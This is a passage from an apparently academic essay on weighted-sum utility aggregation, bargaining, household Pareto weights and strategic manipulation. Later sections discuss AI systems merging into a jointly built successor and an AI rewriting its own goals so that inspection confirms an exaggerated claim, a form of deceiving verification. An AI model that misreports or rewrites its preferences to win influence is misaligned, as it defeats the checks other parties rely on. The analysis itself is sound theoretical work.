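| Bill | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Ann is indifferent and Bill prefers f, but the group chooses g by a wide margin. Each adviser likes f only because they expect the result that the other considers worst. Without Brandl's condition that the group treat its members alike, each member can have two weights, one for beliefs and one for utility. A group could then rely heavily on a geologist's view of where the oil is without giving the geologist a larger share of the oil.

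Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that an average can discard information. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 5 per cent of the balls are white, look at it and put it back. Each is then asked for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball answers 5 per cent, because the number is even only if the other ball was also white. If both answer 5 per cent, the average is also 5 per cent, but an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both balls were white and that the number is certainly even.

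An average with fixed weights also conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose Ana gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.2, an average of 0.55. They then observe something that both consider to have a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Ana's probability rises to 0.97 and Ben's to 0.5, which average 0.74. But if the group applies Bayes' rule to its own 0.55, it gets 0.83. The average of their new probabilities equals 0.83 only if Ana's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.70, because she had given the observation a probability of 0.74 and Ben had given it 0.32. This is Critch's rule applied to beliefs instead of utilities. Pivato and Tchouante mention another solution, by Franz Dietrich, who replaces the ordinary average with a weighted geometric one.

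Pivato and Tchouante prefer not to derive the group's beliefs from the same condition as its utility function, because beliefs are a matter of evidence, whereas weighing people's interests is an ethical question. Their condition uses events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. For example, almost all people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will give a probability close to 1/2 that its tenth decimal digit is even. If the group respects unanimous preferences about prospects that depend on ever more distant digits, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but its beliefs can be anything.

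### The case for letting them bet

These remedies allow a group to overrule all its members. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, think this is sometimes wrong. In one example, a father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever of them does better in the next school test. Each child's utility is the number of years they get. Each child puts their own chance of winning at one third, so they expect 8/3 years from the test and prefer the certain three. A father who adds up their utilities would choose the test, because it gives a total of eight years whoever wins, while the other option gives six. The structure is the same as in the duel, but here it seems harsh to ignore what both children want.

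Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise. The group gives weight k to the sum of its members' expected utilities, each under that member's own beliefs, and weight 1 − k to the expected utility under a single set of group beliefs. They interpret 1 − k as a degree of paternalism. With equal weights on the individuals, a group with k between 0.75 and 0.95 forbids the duel and gives each child three years. The rule fits both intuitions but doesn't explain why the same k should apply to a duel and to a university place.

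The objection from spurious unanimity is strongest against a planner who cites people's agreement as evidence that a policy is good for them. Ana and Ben don't need to convince a planner, and if their machine averaged their beliefs and refused to bet, they could still bet against each other with whatever they own separately. But each of them should ask why the other disagrees. Critch assumes that they already have, and that neither wants to change their mind after learning the other's beliefs. This is a demanding assumption. Robert Aumann proved, in a theorem Mongin cites, that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, then their current probabilities must be equal. So a disagreement that survives full discussion must come from different starting probabilities. If Ana just has information that Ben lacks, Critch suggests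 that Ben might give up some weight in exchange for it, which would be better for him than betting against her.

### Should a poor forecaster lose influence for good?

The change in weights must last for the agreement to be efficient by the agents' own beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben planned to return to equal weights the day after the event. Ana would then offer Ben more influence over later decisions if the event doesn't happen, in exchange for more influence for herself if it does, and he would accept. The new weights therefore apply to every later decision, including those unrelated to the event.

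The loss can be very large. Suppose an event happens on nine of ten days. If Ana gives it a probability of 0.9 each day and Ben gives it 0.2, her weight ends up about 95,000 times his. His weight could recover if he began to predict better than she does, but a weight of zero stays at zero.

Ben can protect himself by being less certain. If he gives Ana's theory a probability of one tenth, he gives any series of observations at least a tenth of the probability that she does. If their weights start equal, his can never fall below 1/11. The first principal on the frozen lake lost all its weight after a single slip because it had given slips zero probability.

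It is still odd that someone should lose their say in how a household spends its money because they were wrong about the weather. Critch calls the result somewhat counterintuitive, and the theorem does not imply that good forecasters deserve more. The loss is easiest to defend between partners who knew each other's beliefs and chose to bet. It is much harder to defend among citizens or members of a family, whose weights are supposed to reflect that their interests matter. For them, the better model is a group that shifts its weights on beliefs but keeps its weights on utilities fixed, so that a poor forecaster loses influence over the group's predictions but not over its goals. Such a group gives up the gains its members expect from betting.

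Agents who do want to bet could limit their losses. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that neither weight may fall below 0.25. In the single-observation example, Ana's expected utility falls from 0.891 to 0.885 and Ben's from 0.837 to 0.822, so both keep most of their expected gain over an equal split, which gives each 0.707. The loser gets 10 per cent of the good. Without the floor, Ben would get 5 per cent if he lost, and Ana would get less than 2 per cent.

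## Whether weights last, and evidence from households

Ana and Ben may agree on weights and later find that one of them does worse under the joint objective than outside it. Unless the agreement is binding, that agent will leave or demand new terms.

The coin toss for the piano already has this problem. Ana and Ben both prefer the toss, worth 0.5 to each, to a sale at the poor price, worth 0.4 to each. But once Ben has won, Ana has nothing to lose by refusing to let him take the piano and insisting that they sell it. If both foresee this, they will sell at the outset, and each will be 0.1 worse off than with a toss they could trust.

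They could each leave a deposit worth more than 0.4 with a neighbour, who returns it only to someone who honours the result. The prospect of future dealings can also deter a loser from refusing. Suppose they face the same choice over a new heirloom every year, and after one refusal they never toss again. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of utility next year. A loser who refuses gains 0.4 at once and gives up 0.1 in every later year, a loss worth 0.1·δ/(1 − δ) today. The loser therefore honours the toss if δ is at least 0.8.

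### When an outside option binds

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) applies this comparison to farmers who help each other through bad years without a court to enforce their promises. A household that breaks the arrangement gets no more help and may also face a direct penalty, such as pressure from its peers or a reprimand from the village council. Its outside option is what it can expect if it leaves.

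In one of their examples, two households with logarithmic utility each harvest one unit a year, with a one-in-ten chance of losing half of it. They can't store food, and there are no direct penalties for leaving the arrangement. Let Ana and Ben be these households, with equal weights and δ = 0.95. Because utility is logarithmic, each one's share of the total harvest equals their weight. If only Ben loses half his crop, Ana should therefore give him 0.25, so that both have 0.75. This lowers her utility by log 1 − log 0.75 = 0.29. Continuing to share in later years is worth only 0.20 to her today, so she would rather keep her crop and leave.

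Ben can keep her in the arrangement by accepting a weight of 0.51 for her. She then gives him 0.235, which lowers her utility that year by 0.27. She keeps the larger weight, so in an ordinary year she consumes 1.02 and Ben 0.98. This raises the value of her future in the arrangement to 0.27, just enough for her to stay. Her weight remains at 0.51 until a year in which she alone loses half her crop. Ben's outside option then binds, and her weight falls to 0.49.

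Ligon and colleagues prove that the best arrangements without enforcement all follow this pattern. Each state of the harvests has its own range of weights, and at either end of the range one household is indifferent between staying and leaving. If last year's weights lie within this year's range, they stay the same. Otherwise they move to the nearer end.

The result looks partly like a loan. Ben receives 0.235 in his bad year and gives back 0.02 in each ordinary year that follows. But the debt has no fixed total, because Ana's weight falls to 0.49 in her own bad year however much Ben has repaid. The lasting change in weight helps both of them, because Ana is willing to give more in Ben's bad year if her reward is spread over many years. If her weight had to return to 0.5 as soon as his bad year was over, she would be willing to give him only about 0.16.

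How much the households can share depends on their patience. In this example, Ligon and colleagues find that the weights eventually stop changing if δ is above about 0.965, and that the households can't help each other at all if it is below about 0.855. Kocherlakota (1996) had already shown in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that, in a similar setting, people end up sharing their risks fully if they are patient enough, but not otherwise. Being able to store food could help or hurt sharing, because a household's stores can serve as a deposit but also make it easier to manage alone.

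Economists who studied rural communities in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Thailand, northern Nigeria, the Philippines and Pakistan had rejected full risk sharing because a household's consumption followed its own income too closely. Ligon and colleagues tested their explanation on six years of data from 106 households in three villages in southern India. They predicted each household's consumption from its income and its consumption in the first year. Their model fitted better than one with fixed weights, and it explained how consumption responded to changes in income. It explained differences between households less well, because wealthier households consumed less than it predicted.

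A weakness of the test is that its model has no saving, although total income in the villages was well above total consumption. In one village, income was almost three times consumption in one year. Ligon and colleagues therefore scaled incomes down until the totals matched. If the gap was real saving, the model omits an important way these families protected themselves.

### Couples with a joint objective

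Most estimates of weights come from married couples. In the collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, a couple reaches an efficient outcome and therefore maximises

μ·u₁ + (1 − μ)·u₂

within its budget. Here μ is the first spouse's weight, which household economists call the Pareto weight. It can depend on the spouses' wages, on how much other income each of them has, on the ratio of women to men in the marriage market, and on the laws about divorce and property. The model doesn't explain how a couple arrives at μ. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) describes the weights as the product of a "black box bargaining process".

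An older approach, the unitary model, treats the couple as one person with a fixed utility function. Only the couple's total income matters, so an extra pound buys the same things whoever receives it. In the collective model, moving a pound from one spouse to the other can change what they buy, because it can change the weight μ. Economists call a variable a distribution factor if it affects the weight but not the couple's tastes or total budget. Such variables are useful because any effect they have on the couple's choices must come through the weight.

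To detect a change in weight, researchers look at things that only one spouse enjoys, such as clothing or free time. A spouse whose weight rises should get more of them. More free time means less paid work, so this spouse's working hours should fall and the other's should rise. Wages are harder to use than distribution factors, because a rise in Ana's wage also makes the couple richer and increases the earnings they give up for each hour she takes off.

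Such data reveal the direction of a change in weight much better than its level. Suppose Ana gets 60 per cent of what the couple spends on private goods. Her weight is then 0.55 if γ = 1/2, 0.6 if γ = 1 and 0.69 if γ = 2, by the relation between weights and shares. Researchers also often see only the household's total spending. *Individual Rather Than Household Euler Equations* (Mazzocco, 2006) shows that they can still identify each spouse's preferences from such totals, but preferences alone don't provide a common scale for the two utilities.

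Differences in patience can also be mistaken for changes in weights. Suppose Ana and Ben have logarithmic utility and fixed, equal weights, with δ = 0.95 for Ana and 0.90 for Ben. An efficient plan gives each of them half in the first year, but it gives Ana 63 per cent ten years later because Ben cares less about the distant future. An economist who assumed that they were equally patient would conclude that Ana had renegotiated. *Consume now or later?* found that the choices of 98.4 per cent of the households in its sample were consistent with stable individual preferences if spouses could differ to a limited extent in patience. The data covered only a short period, though, and a household can satisfy such a theory more easily when we see few of its choices.

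Researchers could also ask couples who decides. *Women's Power in the Household* (Jayachandran and Voena, 2025) defines a woman's household power as her influence over the household's choices, which is close to what μ measures. But a wife who says she takes no part in a decision may stay out of it because she expects to like the result.

### Who receives the child benefit

In the late 1970s, the British government transferred a substantial child allowance to mothers from fathers, who had received it as a tax credit. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used the country's Family Expenditure Survey and found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing at the time of the reform. This should not happen in the unitary model, since the reform mainly changed who received the money.

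Married couples without children showed no similar shift, so a general change in fashion or prices is an unlikely explanation. The form of payment is harder to rule out, because the reform changed it along with the recipient, and people may spend a direct payment differently from a lower tax bill. A larger weight for mothers would also explain the increased spending on children's clothing only if mothers want to spend more on it than fathers do.

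The result is evidence against weights that last for life. Many of these couples must have married before the reform, and if they had fixed their weights at the wedding, a later change in who received the allowance would not have altered how they divided their spending. The result is consistent with efficiency within each period, because a couple can maximise a weighted sum both before and after its weights change.

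### Do couples keep to their weights?

*Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) compares three degrees of commitment between spouses. With full commitment, spouses keep the weights they agreed on at marriage. With limited commitment, they change the weights only when one spouse's outside option binds, as the farmers do. With no commitment, they bargain from scratch in every period.

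Suppose Ana and Ben divide one unit of the good every year, with γ = 1/2 and equal weights at the start. Ben has no alternative. Ana's alternative changes from year to year, and each time both expect the new one to last. If they bargain afresh, they use Nash's solution. Ana's share is then as follows.

| Year | Utility of Ana's alternative | Full commitment | Limited commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
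| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50% | 64% | 87% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 64% | 50% |

In the second year, Ana's alternative is still worth less than the 0.71 she gets from half the good. Under limited commitment she keeps to the agreement, although renegotiating would favour her. Theloudis and colleagues point out that this is already considerable commitment. In the third year, she needs a utility of 0.8 to stay, and her weight rises from 0.5 to 0.57. She keeps this weight in the fourth year, when she no longer has an alternative. An alternative that has disappeared therefore affects the division only under limited commitment.

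Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, used data from the American Consumer Expenditure Survey to test full commitment, under which a couple's weights stay fixed. He derived equations for how a couple's spending should change over time with fixed weights and without commitment. The first set is a special case of the second, so he could test whether the additional terms matter. He strongly rejected fixed weights. The couples' choices were therefore inefficient, judged from the day they married, because a plan with fixed weights could have given both spouses more expected utility. They may still have divided what they had efficiently at any given time.

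The timing of new information matters too. Lise and Yamada (2019), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, tracked each spouse's spending, free time, paid work and housework. The wages that a husband and wife could expect when they married strongly affected how they later divided money and time. In an earlier version, Lise and Yamada (2014) also estimated what happens when relative wages change unexpectedly during a marriage. The effect on the wife's weight was about half as strong as that of wage differences between couples, and it was statistically significant only for large changes. They concluded that spouses insure each other against small shocks and renegotiate after large ones. Limited commitment predicts this, but the effect of a small shock is also harder to detect, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that couples ignore them.

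Theloudis and colleagues object that neither test can separate limited commitment from none, since current shocks can change the weights in both cases. So they looked for effects of past shocks, using about two decades of data on married couples from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. Spouses whose wages had risen unexpectedly worked less, and their partners worked more. Wage shocks from several earlier periods had the same effect as current ones. Theloudis and colleagues rejected both full commitment and no commitment on average, but couples differed widely. Many couples' weights didn't respond to wages at all, as under full commitment, while other couples showed strong signs of renegotiation.

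Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, extended the test to 15 European countries, with survey data from 2005 to 2019. Their version can also reject limited commitment, because the theory predicts the sign of each effect. For example, they would have rejected limited commitment if past good news about a wife's wage had lowered her weight. In general, past wage rises increased the weight of the spouse who received them. They rejected both full commitment and no commitment in all but 4 countries, and did not reject limited commitment. This is the best evidence so far that couples' weights last for a while and then change, although failing to reject limited commitment supports it less strongly than rejecting the two alternatives does.

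The American study assumes that spouses are equally patient, have the same beliefs about the future and have full information about each other. In *Private Information in the Family*, Bellue, Doepke and Tertilt (2024) argue that gaps in what spouses know also help explain why income sharing varies so much between couples. If Ben doesn't know how much Ana earns, she may spend more on herself after a pay rise even though her weight in the couple's weighted sum hasn't changed.

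The degree of commitment matters for policies that try to give wives more power through cash payments. Under full commitment, a payment that starts after the wedding leaves the wife's weight unchanged. Without commitment, it raises her weight only for as long as she receives it. Under limited commitment, it may do nothing if it's too small to make her outside option bind, but the effect of a large enough payment can continue after the payments stop.

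### Building a successor together

Spouses and farmers remain separate agents who can leave. Tim Freeman suggested a way for AI systems to give up that option. Two systems agree on a program for a successor and build it together, each watching the construction to check that the successor runs that program. They then hand it all their resources and shut down. If the program maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, neither original system is left to reopen the deal. The program could even include a coin toss, because the loser would have given up its resources before anyone knew the result.

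Ngo, who raised the objection about Alice, Bob and the cake, replied that this works only if each system's program contains an explicit utility function. The builders could then copy both functions into the successor and add them with the agreed weights. But if a system is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the builders have no function to copy, and the other system can't tell what it is agreeing to.

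A defender of the proposal thought the systems might not need to write their goals as formulas. Each could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, and the successor could maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. To choose the weights, though, they would probably still have to understand what is inside those parts. The defender also expected systems with separable goals to outcompete those without them, because they could merge. That assumes they would be nearly as capable as the other systems, which nobody in the exchange could establish.

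Ngo's second objection is mainly about power. A married couple would avoid inconsistent decisions if one spouse made all of them and gave full weight to the other's interests. Few people would accept this, because they couldn't be sure that the spouse in charge would keep caring about their interests. They would rather keep some power and accept some inefficiency, as countries do with democratic competition. Two AI systems that couldn't verify a successor would have a similar reason to keep their own resources, and their weights would then last only as long as neither could do better by leaving.

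## How agents gain weight by misreporting, splitting and threatening

A group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utility functions has to learn those functions mostly from the members themselves, so each member can gain by misreporting its own. An agent can also gain by changing how many agents the group counts, or by changing what happens if they fail to agree.

### Misreporting preferences

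If a group adds up the numbers its members report, Ana can get 99 per cent of the good by multiplying hers by ten. Ben can reply by multiplying his by a hundred, and neither has any reason to stop. Normalisation ends this contest by dividing each agent's numbers by a measure of how widely they vary.

Under range normalisation, an agent can still gain by misreporting the shape of her utility function. Suppose Ana reports a utility of 0 for every share below 0.99 and 1 for every share of 0.99 or more. Her numbers run from 0 to 1, as the rule requires. Giving her 0.99 of the good gives a total of 1 + √0.01 = 1.1, while giving Ben everything gives a total of only 1, so Ana gets 99 per cent. If Ben makes the same claim about his own share, the group can satisfy only one of them. A fair draw gives each an expected utility of about 0.55, compared with 0.71 if both are honest.

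The same lie works with any list of options. An agent reports 1 for outcomes it prefers to the result it expects, and 0 for those it likes less. When everyone does this, range normalisation becomes approval voting, in which each voter approves or rejects each option and the option with the most approvals wins.

Variance normalisation penalises this lie, because reporting middling outcomes as extreme raises the variance, which lowers the agent's weight. Abram Demski, who writes about AI alignment, describes the method as strategy-proof (nobody gains by lying) as long as everyone agrees on how probable the outcomes are.

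A simple model supports the claim. Let p be the probability of an outcome, u Ana's true utility from it and v the utility she reports. Suppose her report has only a small effect, and that raising an outcome's total raises its chance in proportion to p. Her report then changes each outcome's probability by an amount proportional to p(v − v̄), where v̄ is the average of v. Her expected utility changes in proportion to

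Σ p(v − v̄)u,

which is the covariance of v and u. Every report has the same variance after normalisation, so the covariance is highest when v and u are perfectly correlated, as they are if Ana is honest.

Honesty is no longer best for Ana if her beliefs differ from the group's. When Ana, Ben and Clara chose a use for their spare room, variance normalisation treated the study, the workshop and the gym as equally probable, and the workshop won by 4.45 to the study's 4.35. But Ana can see that the gym has no chance of winning. If she reports its value as 0.5 instead of 0, the standard deviation of her utilities falls from 0.471 to 0.408, and the rule multiplies them by 2.45 instead of 2.12. The study's total rises to 4.67, and it wins.

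In the same model, an agent who assigns an outcome probability q when the group assigns it p does best to multiply the outcome's distance from the average by q/p. For example, an agent who thinks an outcome is ten times as likely as the group does would do best to exaggerate their feelings about it tenfold.

Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, warned Demski that voters' beliefs about outcomes differ widely in practice, and that the method then encourages an especially bad kind of strategic voting. He also thought that the quality of a voting method's outcomes matters more than whether it is strategy-proof. Demski says he didn't follow the whole argument but came away thinking that range normalisation is probably better in practice, because approval voting works quite well. This reasoning is more convincing for elections than for two bargainers, each of whom can set a threshold that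 leaves the other almost nothing.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, recommends fixing the scale across all the decisions that might arise. One reason is that setting the scale separately for each decision can lead to favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. A common scale would also make Ana's lie riskier, because she might later face a choice between a gym and something she likes better.

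### Lying to a bargaining solution

Nash's solution ignores the units of utility, but agents can still lie about the curvature of their utility functions. If Ana and Ben both have γ = 1/2 and no alternatives, honest reports give each of them half the good. If Ana claims that her utility is linear, the product becomes x·√(1−x), where x is her share, and it is largest when she gets two thirds. Kıbrıs (2002) notes that under Nash's rule each agent does best to declare the least concave utility function that fits its known ranking of outcomes, whatever the other agent declares. If Ben also claims linear utility, each again gets half.

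An agent who can also lie about which deals it would accept can do far more damage. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, considers a liar who knows the other agent's preferences. The liar picks the outcome it likes best among those the other agent prefers to no agreement, and claims that every other deal would be worse for it than no agreement. Ana could say this about every share below 0.99. Because Nash's rule allows lotteries, she must also claim that a smaller share would be at least eight times as bad as 0.99 would be good, or the rule would give Ben a small chance of getting everything. Ben then accepts 1 per cent of the good and believes he got a fair deal. If both agents lie like this, they usually reach no agreement.

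Armstrong's sequel, *Lying in negotiations*, extends the result to every rule that uses only the disagreement point and the reported utilities. By claiming a different utility function, a liar can get the outcome the rule would choose for an honest agent with that function.

Not every such rule rewards lying. Suppose a fair draw decides whether Ana or Ben chooses the division. Ana's report matters only if she wins, and then she wants the group to follow her true preferences. Armstrong suspects that the only strategy-proof rules are variants of this one. But the draw gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of only 0.5 each, because the winner takes everything.

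*Lying in negotiations* suggests finding out what the other agent really values, hiding one's own preferences, or dealing with many partners at once, since a lie designed for one may fail with another. People already use all these defences, and a negotiator who deceives others may lose their trust in later deals. Armstrong doesn't discuss the profitable trades that agents will miss if they hide their preferences and so know less about each other.

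### Changing preferences instead of lying

If others can inspect an agent's preferences, the agent can no longer lie about them, but it may gain by changing them. If Ana could make her utility linear before the agents applied Nash's rule, her share would rise from a half to two thirds, a gain of 0.11 by her old utility function. Demski compares the corresponding change under range normalisation to political outrage and black-and-white thinking, which turn mild preferences into extreme ones.

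An agent that cares about others has a similar reason to hide or change its values. Under equal weights, Ana got less than half the good because she cared about Ben and he was selfish. If she hides her concern, they split the good equally and her utility rises from 0.97 to 1.06, including what she gets from Ben's welfare. If she can't hide it, she may prefer never to have cared. Demski proposes that each agent care about another slightly more than that agent cares about it. Two such agents would come to cooperate fully, while a selfish agent would get little. This protects altruists but makes their concern for others depend on how much those others care about them.

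Ngo raised the problem in a discussion with the programmer Wei Dai about AI systems that build a successor together. Suppose one system demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. Even if this begins as a lie, the system might benefit from rewriting itself so that it really does get angry. Inspecting its program would then confirm the claim.

Wei Dai replied that the two systems should use each other's original utility functions, which they might reconstruct from records of their training. He expected a superintelligent system to guess these functions well. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent system could deceive it. Records of the other system's earlier behaviour might not help either, since a real change of goals can look like better concealment. And a system that could reliably discover another's original goals wouldn't need to learn them by watching the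 construction of the successor.

Wei Dai's proposal removes the reward for rewriting one's goals only if both systems agree on which goals count as original. Agreeing on this is hard for agents whose preferences develop through experience, since some changes are the result of learning. He also worried that agents with complicated goals might simplify them to make merging easier, before they understood what they wanted. Ngo thought few agents would want their goals simplified, so agents would have good reason to agree not to compete this way.

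### Splitting into several agents

An agent can sometimes gain weight by splitting, without changing or misstating its preferences. Suppose every agent has a weight of one, and Ana splits into two agents who both want what she wanted. The group now maximises 2√x + √(1−x), where x is the total share of Ana's side. Her side has twice the weight of the other, so at γ = 1/2 it gets four times the share, and its share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If she split into three, it would be 90 per cent.

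The gain is smaller if each copy cares only about its own consumption. The two copies and Ben then get a third of the good each, so Ana's side gets 67 per cent. Some increase seems fair in that case, because more agents have wants of their own. It is harder to justify when the copies share one goal, because splitting then adds no new wants.

If Ana splits into two copies that both have her original utility function, Nash's solution counts that function twice in the product and gives her side 67 per cent, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives her side half. Treutlein objected that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats two agents with the same goal as one, but this also prevents Ana from gaining by splitting.

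*Combining individual preference utility functions*, a short post about merging the preferences of all humans, also raises the concern that simple addition gives too much power to majorities. A comment beneath it proposes a rule that doesn't change if we clone every utility function. The rule divides each agent's utilities by what that agent would expect to lose if a randomly chosen agent decided everything, compared with deciding alone. But agents who want more influence clone only themselves. If Ana becomes two agents, her side is more likely to be chosen, so each copy expects to lose less and gets a larger weight. Her side's weight becomes four times Ben's, and its share at γ = 1/2 rises to 94 per cent. Cloning therefore increases her side's share more under this rule than under simple addition.

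Ana gains nothing by splitting if weights follow resources, because her copies have to divide her resources. The group could also give a fixed weight to each family, firm or country and let its members divide it. Members would then have no reason to multiply, but they might claim to be a separate family, firm or country.

Giving every agent an equal weight also discourages agents from merging. Suppose Ana and Ben form a joint agent with equal weights, and this agent later merges with Clara on equal terms. Clara then has a weight of 1/2, and Ana and Ben have 1/4 each. At γ = 1/2, Clara gets 67 per cent of the good and Ana and Ben get 17 per cent each, so everyone would rather join last. Giving all the original agents equal weights again whenever someone joins removes this advantage.

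Armstrong considers a more extreme case in *Gains from trade*, in which a galactic republic meets a slug that owns one leaf. If both count equally, a large part of the galaxy's production will go to the slug, although the republic represents countless people. He proposes a scale on which an agent's utility is 0 in the status quo and 1 if it controls the other's decisions as well as its own. The republic would gain only a leaf by controlling the slug, so the scale magnifies its preferences enormously and shrinks those of the slug, which could gain a galaxy. The weights therefore usually favour the more powerful agent. Armstrong leaves open what happens when many agents merge one after another, and whether the order matters.

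### An agent that refuses extra resources

Weights that depend on resources can lead an agent to refuse a gift, as readers pointed out in comments on Armstrong's essay. Suppose utility is linear, and Ana has 51 units and Ben has 49. Ana has to turn down 1 more unit if Ben would then get 4 more and overtake her. Armstrong's scale has the same effect because it divides each agent's utility by what control of the other's resources is worth to that agent. This is 49 units for Ana and 51 for Ben, so a unit adds 1/49 to the sum if Ana gets it and only 1/51 if Ben does.

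Curvature weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. If both have γ = 1/2, Ana ends up with 52.4 units when she refuses the offer and 51.3 when she accepts it.

One reader suggested fixing the status quo before the offer arrives, because Ben would like to control whether Ana accepts it. The agents could also insist that a merger leave neither of them worse off than the status quo. Ana and Ben would then keep what they have, because they gain nothing by pooling the same good. Ana could therefore safely accept the extra unit.

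Armstrong prefers to allow occasional losses, arguing that an agent who doesn't know whom it will meet gains more on average if it accepts bad deals as well as good ones. But this depends on how likely the agent is to be on the losing side. If Ana usually meets partners who are slightly richer, she will usually lose everything. Treutlein rejects the rule partly because such losses are possible.

### Threats

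When weights depend on the disagreement point, an agent can gain by making disagreement worse for the other. For example, the piano is worth £500 to Ana and £800 to Ben, and neither gets it without an agreement. Ben would normally take the piano and pay Ana £400. But suppose Ana can burn Ben's boat, which is worth £1,000 to him, at no cost to herself. If she commits to burning it unless they agree, an agreement is worth £1,800 more to them together than disagreement. An equal split gives Ana £900. Ben pays her £900 for a piano worth £800 to him, so he is £100 worse off than if he had never met her.

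Ana has gained £500, half the harm she threatened. In general, a threat that would cost Ben h and Ana c gains her (h − c)/2, so she benefits whenever it would hurt him more than her. If Ben can make an equal threat, each gets £400 again. But if each had to spend £100 to acquire the power to harm the other, both would be £100 poorer.

Threats can also raise an agent's weight when there are no payments. If Ana and Ben divide their usual good and she can lower his disagreement utility from 0 to −0.6, Nash's solution gives her 67 per cent instead of half, and her implied weight rises from 0.5 to 0.59.

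Nash added a stage for such threats to his theory in 1953. Each agent chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point, which Nash's solution then uses as its starting point. Harsanyi extended the idea to larger groups in 1963. Every possible coalition chooses the threat it would carry out in a conflict with everyone else, maximising the weighted utilities of its members minus those of the outsiders. The weights are those implied by the final agreement, and the threats determine how much each agent gets in it. Harsanyi also showed that a member who cared only about their own final payoff would choose the same threat for the coalition.

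Some economists think a theory should measure the effect of threats. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) describe the resulting payoff as the economic worth of a player's position, including the ability to threaten others. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* lets every set of players choose a joint threat and then applies a settlement rule. When players can transfer utility, two axioms single out a rule closely related to Shapley's.

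The theory assumes that agents will carry out their threats. Once talks have failed, Ana gains nothing by burning the boat, so she won't do it if it costs her money. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) models the negotiation as a series of offers, with and without commitment to threats. The results match the standard ones only under further assumptions, and Houba and Bolt conclude that the standard analysis makes these assumptions implicitly.

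Range normalisation rewards threats if the group includes threatened outcomes when it sets the scale, whereas fixed weights on a fixed scale do not. Adding a disaster in which Ana loses her house halved her weight and cut her share from 50 to 20 per cent. If Ben can cause that disaster, the mere possibility of it raises his share to 80 per cent.

### Solutions that depend less on threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor traces the reward for threats to the axiom that an agent never loses by gaining a new action. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver has no steering wheel and so can't swerve, a sensible opponent will. Adding a steering wheel lets the opponent demand that this driver swerve some of the time. The driver then has more options but does worse, so the axiom is less obvious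 than it seems.

Diffractor proposes that each agent's fallback, meaning what it does if talks fail, be its best response to the other's fallback. The agents can coordinate their fallbacks using a shared random signal, and they then split the surplus equally. If burning the boat costs Ana anything, it isn't her best response, so Ben again pays £400. If it costs her nothing, she is indifferent, and the threat remains one of several possible fallbacks. Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them, and no clear definition of what a coalition can achieve when the agents outside it might cooperate or fight each other.

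The proposal also gives agents another reason to change their preferences. If Ana came to enjoy burning boats, burning them would become her best response and her threat would count. Another commenter suggested using what actually happens when talks fail. But agents who always agree never find out what that is, so they would have to rely on cases where others failed to agree.

A later proposal, the ROSE value, requires that the outcome stay the same if we give agents buttons that destroy each other's utility. A commenter illustrated a drawback with a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either sell it or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, the customer pays him only a cent. Throwing away the loaf hurts her and brings him nothing, so refusing to sell it is much like threatening to press such a button. If the ingredients cost him a dollar, he needs to agree on a price of at least that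 much before he bakes. This works for orders placed in advance but is awkward for a shop.

Ray and Vohra (2024) reduce the effect of threats by coalitions. They treat what a coalition could get on its own as a constraint on the agreement, whereas Nash subtracts disagreement utilities from the agents' payoffs. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara can divide £900 and get nothing if they act alone, but Ana and Ben can get £500 without Clara. An equal split already gives Ana and Ben £600 together, so each agent still gets £300 despite their option. Under Shapley's rule, the option increases Ana and Ben's shares and leaves Clara with only £133.

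One critic of these proposals thought the theory needed no repair, because our dislike of threats does not count against it as an account of ideal bargaining. We dislike threats partly because we care about the people they would hurt, but our utility functions should already include that concern. We also live under moral and legal agreements that rule out most threats, so imagining a negotiation in which anything is allowed feels like abandoning those agreements.

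This is a good defence of the theory as a prediction of what agents with no prior agreements would do. It is a weaker reason for agents to adopt the rule, because the rule would encourage them to invest in ways of hurting each other, and some threats would be carried out whenever talks failed. Armstrong distinguishes threats from offers by whether they worsen or improve the status quo. This distinction is easy to apply when Ana and Ben trade goods they already own, since each can go home with what they brought. It is harder to apply when they disagree about who owned the goods before the trade.

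## What an equitable agreement would be

Suppose Ana and Ben make no threats, report their preferences honestly and want an agreement both consider fair. They still have to decide what should be equal. They could weight their utilities equally, gain equally from the agreement, have equal chances of getting the good, or start as equal owners of it and trade freely.

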